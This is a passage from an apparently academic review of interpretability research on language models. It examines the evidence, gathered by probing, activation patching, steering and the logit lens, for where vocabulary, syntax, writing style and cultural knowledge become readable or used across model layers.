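In the annotation scheme used to train the probes, "him" or "he" is one step from its verb in all three questions. But compared with the first question, the probes put the two words further apart in the second and closer together in the third. Both differences appeared at more than half the layers in every model and were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 against a baseline distance of 2 to 3. Chen and Chin also found that the distance between "what" and the embedded subject ("him" or "he") was larger in the third question than in the first at 94% of layers in the median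 model.

These effects are so broad that the layer where they peak means little. The second and third questions each differ from the first in their distance from "what", but in none of the 13 models did the two differences peak at the same layer. Chen and Chin consider it opportunistic to report only the peak, and they report the share of layers instead.

The three questions also contain different words, and "he ate" may have a different hidden state from "him eat" for that reason alone. Chen and Chin therefore first kept the main verb the same, comparing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The order of the distances stayed the same in all 13 models. They then used activation patching to replace the hidden state of a verb like "expect" with that of a verb like "think", or the reverse, without changing the text. In eight models, including Gemma 3 4B, this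 moved the two distances in opposite directions, as predicted. One possible explanation they offer is a theory in which certain clauses form closed units. They measured the effect only on later hidden states, so it is not known whether the model's output depends on it.

### Function words in the first layers

Function words carry much of the structure of English. The longer education phrase needs "of", "in" and "between" to place its descriptions after the noun. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) found in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* that these words stand out early. For each token, they checked whether other tokens with hidden states pointing in a similar direction had longer or shorter vectors. They call a token a repelling magnet if those vectors tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long.

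In the early layers of five models, including Gemma 3 1B, the repelling magnets were mostly function words. The correlation between a token's magnet score and whether it was a function or content word reached 0.8, then declined in later layers. A word like "of" is a function word wherever it occurs, so its embedding could already encode this distinction. The distinction may therefore appear early for the same reason that word identity does.

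The researchers then tested BERT by replacing the hidden states of strong repelling magnets with zeros. They compared the effect on word-class labelling with the effect on sentiment classification:

| Layer changed | Word class, magnets | Word class, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 91.5% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 77.9% |
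| 2 | 11.3% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 89.6% |

Removing strong attracting magnets from the last three layers had the opposite effect. Accuracy on sentiment fell to between 70% and 85%, while accuracy on word classes stayed at 90% or more. This supports the idea that BERT needs grammatical information in its early layers and information about meaning in its late ones. But zeroing a hidden state removes all the information at that position, including the word's identity, so the damage can't be attributed to grammar alone. Liu and colleagues ran the removal test only in BERT, so it's unclear whether Gemma would show the same split.

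### A relation that needs the middle layers

Some relations depend on several words. In "John promised Mary to leave", a model that picks the noun nearest to "leave" will wrongly choose Mary. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) used 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half with verbs like "promised" and half with verbs like "told". They asked seven models for the subject of the second verb, and trained linear probes to find the same answer in the models' hidden states.

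The probes usually did better than the models. The gap was largest for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 0.6B, which answered 25.0% of the questions about "promised" sentences correctly, while a probe reached 90.3%. But the probe could have learned which verbs behave like "promised". All eight German sentences of this type used the same verb, *versprach*. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs left out of training, accuracy on these sentences fell by at least 30 points at the probes' best layers in the six smaller models.

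Qwen3 14B passed this control, with probes staying above 0.9 on both familiar and new verbs between layers 12 and 25 of 40. Probes trained on the embeddings learned nothing useful in any model. This is good evidence that a relation between words, rather than a property of one word, becomes readable in the middle layers of a large enough model.

The evidence for a gap between the syntax a probe can read and the syntax the model uses is weaker. Qwen3 14B chose the right paraphrase for only 58.3% of the "promised" sentences, while the probe scored 100%. Lu and colleagues treat this as a failure that persists in large models. However, the same model got 94% and 96% of these sentences right in two other multiple-choice formats that averaged over the order of the options. Much of the apparent gap may come from how they asked the question.

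They also used patching to find where the information affects the answer. In two models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at or near the layer where the probe did best. In two instruction-tuned models, it worked best ten layers later, at layer 26 instead of 16 and layer 27 instead of 17. But each search began at the probe's best layer and moved to later layers, so it could not have found an effect in an earlier one. Only Qwen3 0.6B could be compared with and without instruction tuning.

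Other work also distinguishes what probes can read from what models do. Lu and colleagues cite He, Nie and colleagues (2025), who found that hidden states carry more information than appears in the final outputs. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compares 32 models and finds that the accuracy of a structural probe doesn't predict how well a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A peak in a syntax probe's accuracy in late layers would therefore be poor evidence that the model uses syntax in those layers.

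### When form has two peaks

A grammatical signal could also be strong near both ends of a model and weaker in between. The hidden state for a token starts as that token's embedding and ends as a prediction of the next token. After "the development", the state for "development" starts with information about that noun, but by the last layer it represents a prediction of likely next tokens, such as the preposition "of". A probe for the class of the current word might therefore become less accurate with depth while a probe for the class of the next word becomes more accurate. A measure that mixes the two could show two peaks.

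Some results hint at two peaks, one in the early layers and one in the late layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid a word from BERT, removing word-class information harmed its predictions most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. In Gemma 3 4B, modifier structure had its highest values at layers 2 and 30, although the evidence for the second peak was weak. But the similarity of syntax twins stayed roughly level across the layers of the models that Acevedo and colleagues tested, including a larger Gemma 3, so two peaks are not a general feature of syntax.

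Gemma 3 4B has two syntactic peaks of almost equal height, and the peak for lexical domain lies between them. If both syntactic peaks are real, a slightly different set of texts could move the higher one from before the lexical peak to well after it, reversing the order of vocabulary and syntax. Using the centre of mass would not solve this problem, because two equal peaks at layers 2 and 30 would give an average of 16, where the signal might be weak. Training separate probes for the current and the next word would be more useful. If only the next-word probe improved near the top layers, the late peak would reflect what the model is about to write.

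### Which grammatical signals come late

How early a grammatical signal appears depends mainly on how much of it a single word reveals. Word classes and the split between function and content words are readable from the first layers, and inflection is readable at every depth. Relations such as who is to leave in "John promised Mary to leave" require attention to combine several words, and the best evidence is that they become readable in the middle layers. In BERT, whole-clause structure appears in later layers than small phrases. The two develop together in GPT-2, and clause type has effects across most layers in newer models. None of these studies found a syntactic relation that becomes readable only near the output of a left-to-right model.

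The part of premise 2 about syntax therefore holds for some relations between words, if "later" means later than word identity. There is little evidence that it holds for the features Jackson and colleagues measured, which were mostly word classes and links within small phrases. For example, a description after the noun often begins with a preposition such as "of", which is easy to recognise in early layers.

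Descriptions before the noun raise a different problem. In "students' intercultural communication skill development", "communication" is clearly a modifier only once "skill" follows it. Until then, "students' intercultural communication" could be the whole phrase. Gemma processes text from left to right, so no layer can settle this at the position of "communication". The model can predict that another noun will follow, but the structure becomes certain only at a later *token*.

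## Where style can be read and where it is used

Premise 2 is that style, like syntax, appears in later layers than vocabulary. Jackson and colleagues gave no layer-by-layer values for hedging, boosting or the passive, so the evidence has to come from other models. Vocabulary is also part of a writer's style, so a signal of style in those models may partly be the vocabulary signal that, under premise 1, appears in early layers.

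### How much of style is vocabulary

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, measured this overlap by removing parts of the language from novels. They trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens by one of eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Herman Melville and Mark Twain. They calculated each model's loss on a book left out of its training. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a low loss means good predictions. In all ten repetitions, each novelist's model predicted the left-out book best.

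They repeated the training on three altered versions of the texts:

| Version | "The development of skills" becomes | Novelists reliably distinguished |
|---|---|---|
| Intact text | the development of skills | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | – development – skills | 6 of 8 |
| Function words only | the – of – | 5 of 8 |
| Word classes only | determiner, noun, preposition, noun | 3 of 8 |

The models trained only on content words and those trained only on function words both did worse than the models trained on intact text, and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.10). The models trained on word classes alone, the version with the least vocabulary, did worst and did not reliably distinguish the novelists on average (p = 0.14).

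The comparison may be unfair to word classes, though. Stropkay and colleagues trained each model until its loss fell to 3.0 or lower, and describe the same method for the altered texts. Guessing evenly among about 45 word-class tags already gives a loss of ln 45, or 3.8, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The word-class models could therefore have met the target after learning very little about how each novelist builds a sentence.

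Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, give more weight to word order. They fine-tuned language models to name which of 27 novelists had written a single sentence of 20 to 50 words, and tested them on novels left out of the fine-tuning. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, Flan-T5 XL did worse than a simple classifier that only counts words. But they did not retrain the models on shuffled text, so some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar input. Their results on content words agree with those of Stropkay and colleagues. Masking random words lowered accuracy more than masking the same number of common function words, by about 8 percentage points in Llama-3 8B and 0.5 in Flan-T5 XL. The Flan-T5 result is more reliable, because Llama-3 could already name the novelist for a third of the excerpts before fine-tuning and had probably memorised many of the books.

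Style therefore includes both vocabulary and arrangement. This makes "vocabulary early, style late" an odd claim, since it compares vocabulary with something that includes vocabulary. A late peak for style would support premise 2 only if the researchers had first removed the contribution of individual words.

### When topic looks like style

Content words also reveal what a book is about, as Stropkay and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on some of Melville's novels may predict an unseen one well because they all mention ships. In academic writing, too, if one researcher writes about classrooms and another about alloys, a probe meant to recognise their styles can succeed by detecting the topic.

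The remedy is to compare texts on the same topic. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this with German texts written by humans or AI models. The hardest set contained 61 chat messages by students and 239 AI messages on the same topics, all cut to 25 words. Laubrock kept each student's message and its AI counterparts together when dividing the data, so a classifier could not gain by recognising a topic from its training set.

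Laubrock reports the results as $d'$, which comes from a measure called AUC. Here, AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text. Then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUC}),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a $d'$ of 0. A negative $d'$ means that the scores tend to put the texts in the wrong order.

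| What the classifier used | $d'$ | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| Average embedding of the text's tokens | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| Hidden state two thirds of the way up (median across models) | 1.35 | 0.83 |

Even with topic controlled, a word count did at least as well as a typical probe on a deep layer, and much of the difference was already detectable in the embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. The deep probes in the table used only the last position of the prompt. Probes that averaged over the message had a $d'$ between 1.30 and 2.48, depending on the model and layer, so some layers improved on the embeddings. Researchers who report only the deep layers could still mistake a difference in vocabulary for an abstract representation of style.

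Matching the topics did not make the signal carry over to other kinds of text either. Laubrock trained probes on newspaper articles and applied them to the chats. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, the probes ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a median $d'$ of about −0.5. Some features that indicated AI writing in the articles indicated human writing in the chats.

### Layers where probes can read style

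The result that most resembles premise 2 comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. They wanted Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, to write like a particular user. For each of the user's texts $y_i$, they had GPT-3.5 write another text $\hat{y}_i$ in response to the same input $x_i$. The user's style vector at layer $\ell$ is the average difference between the hidden states:

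$$s^\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h^\ell(x_i, y_i) - h^\ell(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\right].$$

Probes distinguished the user's texts from the GPT-3.5 texts at every layer, with an AUC that stayed above 0.85 and rose with depth. Adding the style vector during generation worked best from about layer 15 upwards.

However, the probes separated human text from machine text, not one user from another, so they may have found general signs of machine writing. That would explain why every layer did so well. The style vectors also partly capture vocabulary. For one user who wrote headlines, the five tokens closest to the style vector were a colon, "ips" (from "Tips"), "for", "What" and "Need". Zhang and colleagues also judged the steering by how many words and phrases the output shared with the user's real text. Their late layers may therefore be good places to influence word choice, contrary to what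 premises 1 and 4 would suggest.

Translations can match content more closely, because two people can translate the same paragraph. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, used novels in seven languages, each with two published English translations. They gave Gemma 2 a prompt with 20 example translations, either by a human translator or by the model itself, and probed the last token of the prompt. The probe predicted with about 95% accuracy whether a separate classifier would label the coming translation as human or machine in style. Accuracy peaked halfway up both models, at layer 13 of 26 in the 2B model and layer 21 of 42 in the 9B model. As with the user texts, the contrast was mainly between human and machine writing. As in Lee's study, the peak could not have been at the very bottom, because the probe read only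 the last token.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, come closest to comparing vocabulary with syntax. They took writing by a target author and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrite it four times, each time changing only one dimension, such as vocabulary, syntax or tone. They subtracted the average hidden state of the rewrites from that of the original to get a direction for that dimension. At each layer, they tested how often the target author's other writing scored higher along this direction than someone else's.

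Most of the six dimensions in this test peaked in the middle layers, with tone and perspective highest between layers 10 and 20 of 28. Tran and colleagues plot curves for vocabulary and syntax but don't state where either peaks, and both may be among the exceptions. The layer results therefore can't establish whether vocabulary or syntax comes first.

The direction for vocabulary worked almost as well as the one for syntax when Tran and colleagues added each to the same middle layers (8 to 18). The output's similarity to the target style was 0.310 for vocabulary and 0.333 for syntax, and the two preserved meaning about equally well (0.724 and 0.727). The directions for all the dimensions also had a large component in common. After removing it, Tran and colleagues found that the directions for vocabulary and syntax pointed away from those for perspective and "structure" (the organisation of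 the whole text). This suggests that if hidden states do separate levels of style, they separate local choices, including both vocabulary and syntax, from the organisation of a text.

The rewrites did not isolate each dimension perfectly. GPT-4.1 judged that the intended dimension had changed the most in 98.5% of the vocabulary rewrites and 87.0% of the syntax rewrites, but in only 25.5% of the structure rewrites. Each direction also runs from a model's rewrite to a human original, so the component the directions share may partly reflect some other difference between human and machine writing. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect the model that wrote the rewrites.

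*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) makes a stronger claim about late layers. Enkhbayar looked for neurons (single entries in the middle of a feed-forward block) in GPT-2 Medium that responded differently to Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and to GPT-4's imitations of it. The paper states that layers 0 to 15 show little difference and that this confirms a late location for style. But the neuron analysis covered only layers 16 to 23, so it can't support a comparison with the earlier ones. The text also gives a maximum effect size of 1.4 standard deviations, at layer 18, but a table gives 3.12, at layer 21.

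Enkhbayar zeroed the 50 neurons in layer 21 that best distinguished Melville from the imitations, then had GPT-2 continue passages from the story. The score for literary style rose rather than fell, from 0.793 to 0.997. This is weak evidence, because the experiment used only three prompts and the score was based on features such as word length and commas, but it is another case where information that could be read from the model was not needed for its output.

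Style can also remain readable close to the output. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, had Qwen3.5-4B answer each prompt 30 times and found the two main directions in which the answers' hidden states varied at the second-to-last layer. Of these directions, 72.8% matched a stylistic control that people had asked for, such as formality, compared with 38.4% of the directions found in text embeddings from a separate model. The study covered no other layer, so it doesn't show whether style was already as readable in earlier layers.

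### The same readable features, used at different depths

These probes place style anywhere from the middle of a model to the top, and most of them don't show where the model uses it. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) compared where style can be read with where the model uses it. They studied encoders that had learned to recognise who wrote a passage of academic prose. Given an anchor passage, each encoder should score another passage by the same team of researchers higher than one by a different team.

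All the encoders started from the same pretrained model, ModernBERT-base, and learned from the same data. They differed in how they compared two passages after the last layer. The first method averages the hidden states of each passage and measures the similarity of the two averages. The second compares the passages token by token. For each token in passage $a$, it finds the most similar token in passage $b$, and then adds up these best matches:

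$$s(a,b) = \sum_i \max_j \cos(h_i^a, h_j^b).$$

Here $\cos$ is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. In a 130-token passage, a distinctive use of one word makes up less than 1% of an average, but the token-by-token method can match it separately. A third method does the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens.

In a search for passages by the same team, the averaging encoder found 12.1% of them in its first 20 results, while the token-by-token encoder found 48.5%.

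#### What the probes found

Probes did not show that the better encoder had learned more about style. Kulumba and colleagues trained them at every layer to predict nine kinds of feature, including word length, punctuation, sentence length, hedges and the frequency of function words. The results were nearly identical for all three methods, and similar for an off-the-shelf encoder trained to search by meaning. For average word length, the best $R^2$ was between 0.575 and 0.580 in all four cases.

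The features were also about equally readable at every layer, which is evidence against a late peak for this kind of style. Many of them, such as the frequency of "the", are close to word counts, which averaged embeddings already reveal. The test didn't measure how sentences fit together, and Kulumba and colleagues note that the hidden states could differ in ways their probes didn't cover.

#### How the patching worked

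To find where the encoders used authorship, the researchers ran activation patching on triplets of passages: an anchor, a passage by the same team and a passage by another team. At one layer, they replaced the hidden states of the other team's passage with those of the same-team passage, then scored the result against the anchor ($s_{\text{patched}}$).

The usual measure, recovery, is the share of the gap between the two original scores that the patch closes. With invented scores of 0.80 for the same-team passage, 0.60 for the other team's and 0.75 after the patch, recovery is 75%. With scores of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.73, it is 300%, because the gap is so small. Kulumba and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a second measure, rank recovery. It is the share of triplets in which the same-team passage $p$ still scores higher than the other team's passage $n$ after the patch:

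$$r = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[s_{\text{patched}}(a_t,p_t) > s_{\text{patched}}(a_t,n_t)\right].$$

The set $T$ contains only triplets that the encoder ranks correctly without a patch, and chance is 0.5. The consolidation layer is defined as the first layer where $r$ exceeds 0.75.

| Scoring method | Best $R^2$ for word length | Consolidation layer (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.575 | 10 |
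| Pairs of tokens | 0.579 | 15 |
| Token by token | 0.580 | 16 |

The same features were readable, but the depth at which authorship affected the score differed by five or six layers. On this evidence, even models with the same architecture can use style at different layers. The depth depends on what the model must do with the information after its last layer.

#### How the study controlled for topic

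In the basic condition, the anchor, the same-team passage and the other team's passage all came from the same academic field, so an encoder couldn't succeed just by distinguishing education from engineering. This didn't control for narrower topics, and a team often writes several papers on one problem. In a stricter condition, the same-team passage came from a different field than the anchor, while the other team's passage shared the anchor's field, so a preference for similar topics would favour the wrong answer. The gap between the scoring methods was about the same in this condition, so topic is unlikely to explain the gap.

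In a third condition, the two teams shared at least one member. The encoders made far more mistakes (34% to 44%, compared with 2% to 10% in the basic condition), as expected if they can tell individual writers apart.

#### Why averaging might need earlier layers

Kulumba and colleagues predicted the difference from how training adjusts each encoder. When the score depends on an average of $m$ tokens, each token receives $1/m$ of the correction, however distinctive it is. The encoder has to spread information about authorship across the passage so that it survives averaging, and the researchers argue that it must do so by the middle layers. In token-by-token scoring, only the best-matching tokens receive a correction, so the upper layers can keep refining them individually.

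Averaging and token-by-token scoring, which sums the best matches, both ignore token order. Both still get information about order from the hidden states, where attention has already put it. Their claim that token-by-token scoring can distinguish two passages with the same function words in a different order, while averaging can't, is therefore wrong as stated.

There is another reason to treat the layer numbers with caution. The upper layers of an encoder depend only on the hidden states they receive. If a patch replaced all of them, those layers would repeat their run on the same-team passage, and recovery would be almost complete at any depth. The low values in the early layers suggest that the patches replaced less than the method describes, perhaps only some positions. The averaging encoder also combined states from several layers before averaging, which gave it direct access to the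 middle layers and may itself have led to earlier use. The study used only 148 triplets from ten teams and one pretrained encoder.

#### A brief reliance on matching words

Kulumba and colleagues repeated the patching at eight points in training. In the averaging encoder, the layer where recovery rose moved from 15 at step 3,000 to 9 at the end of training. In the token-by-token encoder, recovery was high at layers 5 to 10 at step 1,500, but by step 5,000 this peak had gone and recovery was concentrated from layer 19 upwards.

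They propose that the encoder first used a shortcut, matching identical words in the two passages. As the wrong answers became harder to reject, the shortcut failed and the encoder came to rely on later layers, which carry more context. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to a vocabulary signal in early layers followed by a more abstract style signal in later ones. But the two appeared at different times in training, not together in the finished model. The explanation is also untested. Masking the shared words at step 1,500 would show whether the early peak depended on them.

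Unlike these encoders, Gemma learned to predict the next token and has no scoring method for authorship. Jackson and colleagues averaged Gemma's hidden states only after training, for a probe that could not change the model's layers. Researchers have to test Gemma's own output to find where it uses style, if it does.

### A signal that the model reads wrongly

A model may use a style signal in the wrong direction. Laubrock asked language models whether a human or an AI had written each text, and scored each text by the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. On the short chats, Gemma 3 4B's answers had a $d'$ of −0.21 before post-training, the stage that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant, and −0.72 afterwards. These negative values mean that human messages tended to get higher "AI" scores than AI messages, although probes could tell the two apart. Most of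 the post-trained models that Laubrock analysed treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this set relied more on verbs.

To locate the change, Laubrock compared versions of Apertus 1.5 8B from before and after training on example conversations. On textbook summaries, $d'$ fell from 0.43 to −0.04. A hybrid that took the first 8 of its 32 layers from the earlier version and the rest from the later one scored 0.59. So the later version's upper layers could still produce good answers when the lower layers came from the earlier version.

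Patching gave a more precise location. At layer 16, replacing the later version's hidden states for the summary with the earlier version's changed almost nothing ($d'$ = −0.11), but replacing those for the question that followed the summary restored the ability to tell the texts apart (0.41). Locating where a model uses style therefore requires specifying the tokens as well as the layer. Below layer 14, the summary's states did contribute in Apertus, but not in a second model, OLMo 2 7B.

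In a further experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news texts with correct labels for human or AI authorship. The model's answers became nearly perfect on other news texts from the same source ($d'$ = 4.28) and good on the newspaper articles (2.18), but fell below chance on the chats (−0.58). The model had learned to use a real difference between human and AI writing, but that difference was reversed in the chats. The same could happen with nationality. Jackson and colleagues' probe transferred poorly between two families of academic prompts, and they did not test it on any other kind of text.

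## Where cultural differences are represented

Researchers who look for culture inside language models mean at least four different things by the word. Jackson and colleagues' nationality probe may have detected only a label in the prompt. Other studies look for knowledge of cultural facts, for a culture's way of writing, or for its values. Each sense calls for different test material:

| Sense of "culture" | Two cases that differ in it |
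|---|---|
| Label in the prompt | "You are a British academic" and "You are a Chinese academic" |
| Cultural facts | Zeus as the Greek sky god and Jupiter as the Roman one |
| Way of writing | a slogan built on wordplay and a slogan built on two balanced clauses |
| Values | supporting and opposing a plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones |

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, so a probe trained on one kind of cultural difference may not detect others. For example, a probe that detects the persona label may not detect cultural facts, style or values, and a probe can separate Greek gods from Roman ones without any persona.

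### Recognising a god and naming one

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested cultural facts in 18 open models. They took 27 roles from a standard index of folklore motifs, such as the supreme sky god, and identified the figure who fills each role in ten mythologies. This gave 270 entities, which they used in three tests:

- A linear probe had to pick the right mythology out of ten from the hidden states of a name, in sentences like "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god".
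- In a multiple-choice question, the model saw the ten figures who share a role and had to choose the one from a given mythology.
- In an open question, the model had to produce that name itself.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, at its best layer | 0.79 | 0.61–0.88 |
| Multiple choice | 0.67 | 0.20–0.96 |
| Open question in English | 0.26 | 0.09–0.43 |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures but fail to turn this information into the right words. Guessing would score 0.10 on the probe's task, but a classifier that saw only the letters of each name scored 0.60, so spelling alone reveals a lot. Seventeen of the 18 probes did significantly better than this classifier. The exception, the probe on Gemma 4 E2B, scored 0.61.

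However, the probe identifies a culture from a name, while the open question requires the model to produce a name from a culture. Someone may recognise Perun as a Slavic god without being able to recall the name when asked for a Slavic god. The name also comes first in the probe's sentences, and these models process text from left to right, so the probed states reflect the name alone and contain nothing about the god's role. Chelombitko and colleagues did not probe the prompts that the models answered wrongly, so their results don't show that the missing name was present in those hidden states.

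The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, because choosing from a list of names requires recognition rather than recall. Five models scored higher on multiple choice than their probes did, so a probe's accuracy is not an upper limit on the information in a model. Gemma 4 26B, for example, scored 0.96, while its probe scored 0.69.

The evidence is also mixed on whether models replace less familiar gods with those of a dominant tradition. In 49% of their multiple-choice errors on Roman figures, models chose the Greek figure with the same role. But when a model failed all five wordings of an open question, its five wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing than like one dominant name replacing the right one. Asking in English rather than Modern Greek raised the share of Greek figures that models named by 24 percentage points, but asking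 in English rather than Mandarin lowered the share of Chinese figures they named by 7 points.

### When culture begins to affect the answer

To find where the correct name appears, Chelombitko and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. They looked for the depth at which the first token of the correct name was the top prediction in 5% of cases. All 18 models reached this point between 88% and 97% of the way through their layers. The depth at which the probes peaked varied much more between model families.

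The lens is biased towards late layers because the model learned $W_U$ only for the last hidden state, and an earlier layer may hold the same information in a form that $W_U$ can't decode. Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge this and offer activation patching as a second test. They swapped hidden states between prompts about different mythologies, such as Greek and Finnish, and checked whether the model then ranked the other culture's name higher. The effect was near its baseline in the first third of the layers and peaked at a median relative depth of 0.89. At the peak, the patch reversed the ranking in 75% of cases in the median model. But a patch so close to the output may just carry over a nearly finished answer.

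Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found a way to distinguish a transferred answer from a transferred culture. They were studying why models know local facts but often give American ones. When asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, for example, GPT-4o answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. For the patching, they gave Gemma 2 9B questions with one American and one local option, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name, and numbered the options 1 and 2. The prompt that supplied the hidden state also specified the country, and labelled its options A and B. The patched model could then respond in three ways:

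| Patched model's answer | What the patch carried over |
|---|---|
| Number of the American option | nothing that changed the answer |
| Number of the local option | the culture, from which the model worked out its own answer |
| A letter | the finished answer |

The number labelling the local option became likely at about layer 23 of 42 and unlikely again at layer 30, after which the model mostly answered with a letter. Culture therefore began to affect the answer about 55% of the way through the layers, and the hidden state contained the answer by about 71%. The late peak in the mythology study probably partly reflects the layer at which the answer forms.

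Veselovsky and colleagues also turned the label into a steering vector. They averaged the difference between hidden states for prompts with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey", and added the result while the model answered. This worked best from about layer 19 to 28. A vector made only from questions about names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 0.426 to 0.667. The same vector barely helped on a broader test of cultural knowledge (0.752 to 0.769), and stating the country in the prompt worked better on both (1.000 and 0.860). Since one option was always American, the vector might partly mean "not American". When a further test offered options from several cultures, a vector averaged over other cultures still helped.

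The best layer for such steering varies between models. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) describes a system that adds a vector for a language, rather than a country, to bring out cultural knowledge. In Qwen2.5-72B, the system uses layer 26 of 80 because that layer performed best during development.

### Confusion between neighbouring cultures

The mythology probes suggest that models represent cultures in clearly separate ways. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) suggests the separation is less clear. The first version of the paper, which called the method CultureScope, reported that representations of less-documented cultures are entangled with those of dominant ones. The revised version follows a question through the layers to see when the right culture appears.

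Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about everyday life, such as what school cafeterias serve in Ethiopia, followed by an instruction to answer with a single term. They saved Llama's hidden states for the instruction and trained a second language model to describe them in words, with separate adjustments for each layer. As the layers progressed, the subject tended to appear in the descriptions first, then the culture, then an answer. For a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, Japanese snacks appeared at layers 10 to 14, Korean ones at layer 18, and Llama's eventual answer, *hotteok*, at layer 22.

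The right country appeared in later layers when it was less well represented. On average, the descriptions first mentioned China at layer 12.8 of 32, the United States at 13.2, Azerbaijan at 18.4 and Algeria at 21.9. Before mentioning Algeria, they often mentioned North Africa, France or Morocco.

Some of this delay may come from the model that writes the descriptions. If it seldom produces the word "Algeria", it will need a clearer signal to do so. It may also name a familiar country when a hidden state is unclear. Japan was the most common wrong answer for every country tested in Llama, and in Gemma 3 4B it was the United States. Yu and colleagues showed that hidden states from science questions produce much less accurate descriptions, so the descriptions do depend on the states, but this doesn't prove that every wrong country comes from them. Because the questions usually name the country,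 the method may partly track how that label spreads from the question to the instruction, rather than when the model recalls cultural facts.

Cultures can be entangled in a model's hidden states and still be separable. For example, the states for Algeria and Morocco might lie close together, far from those for Japan. A linear probe can still distinguish Algeria from Morocco if the two differ consistently along one direction, while a program that describes the states in words may confuse them. The results from the mythology probes and *CulTrace* could therefore both be correct, even for the same model.

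*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) reports that cultural differences are weakly represented in much of the network. The study compared how people and eight language models adapted dishes to other countries. Human adaptations differed more from the original when the two countries were culturally further apart, but the models mostly failed to reproduce this pattern. For example, a human recipe for Jamaican couscous combined Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while a model's version relied mainly on Jamaican ones.

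Carichon and colleagues then ran the recipes back through the models and applied the logit lens at five layers: the embeddings, the middle layer and the last three. They compared the decoded words using measures based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two word distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, this is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)},$$

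which is 0 when the distributions are identical. Three measures of cultural difference, two of them based on unexpected combinations of words, were small in the early and middle layers and larger near the output. Carichon and colleagues infer that the models encode cultural differences weakly and only partly recover them at the end.

We would expect the logit lens to show this pattern even if the information is present earlier, because $W_U$ reads early layers poorly. In the mythology study, the lens also showed almost nothing until the last layers, although probes could identify cultures in earlier ones. The late differences were larger for human recipes than for the models' own. The same models processed both, so the differences must be weak partly because of what the models' recipes contain. The results also don't support premise 1, because the measure closest to vocabulary, the share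 of words that newly appear or disappear, stayed about the same at all five layers.

### Hong Kong and Mainland Chinese style

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs*, studied a culture's way of writing, which is closer than facts about gods and snacks to the rhetorical differences that interested Jackson and colleagues. They collected the Hong Kong and Mainland Chinese titles of 1,530 English-language films, along with 2,837 advertising slogans. For example, the Mainland title of *Sleepless in Seattle* is nearly literal, while the Hong Kong title means "The Sky of Destiny".

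Wang and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from Qwen3 8B to distinguish the two styles. To find out what the probe relies on, they shuffled the tokens of each text and compared the probability it gave the correct label before and after. For Hong Kong texts, the probability stayed close to 1 or rose. For many Mainland texts, it fell from about 1 to about 0.

Shuffling keeps every token but destroys the order. A shuffled Hong Kong slogan still contains its Cantonese and English words. English words make up 12.36% of tokens in Hong Kong slogans and 1.47% in Mainland ones. A Mainland slogan against drink-driving translates as "If you drink, don't drive. If you drive, don't drink." Its effect depends on repeating the same words in reverse order, and shuffling removes that pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model recognises Hong Kong style by isolated words and Mainland style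 by structure. If they are right, even the difference between two cultures may be neither purely lexical nor purely structural.

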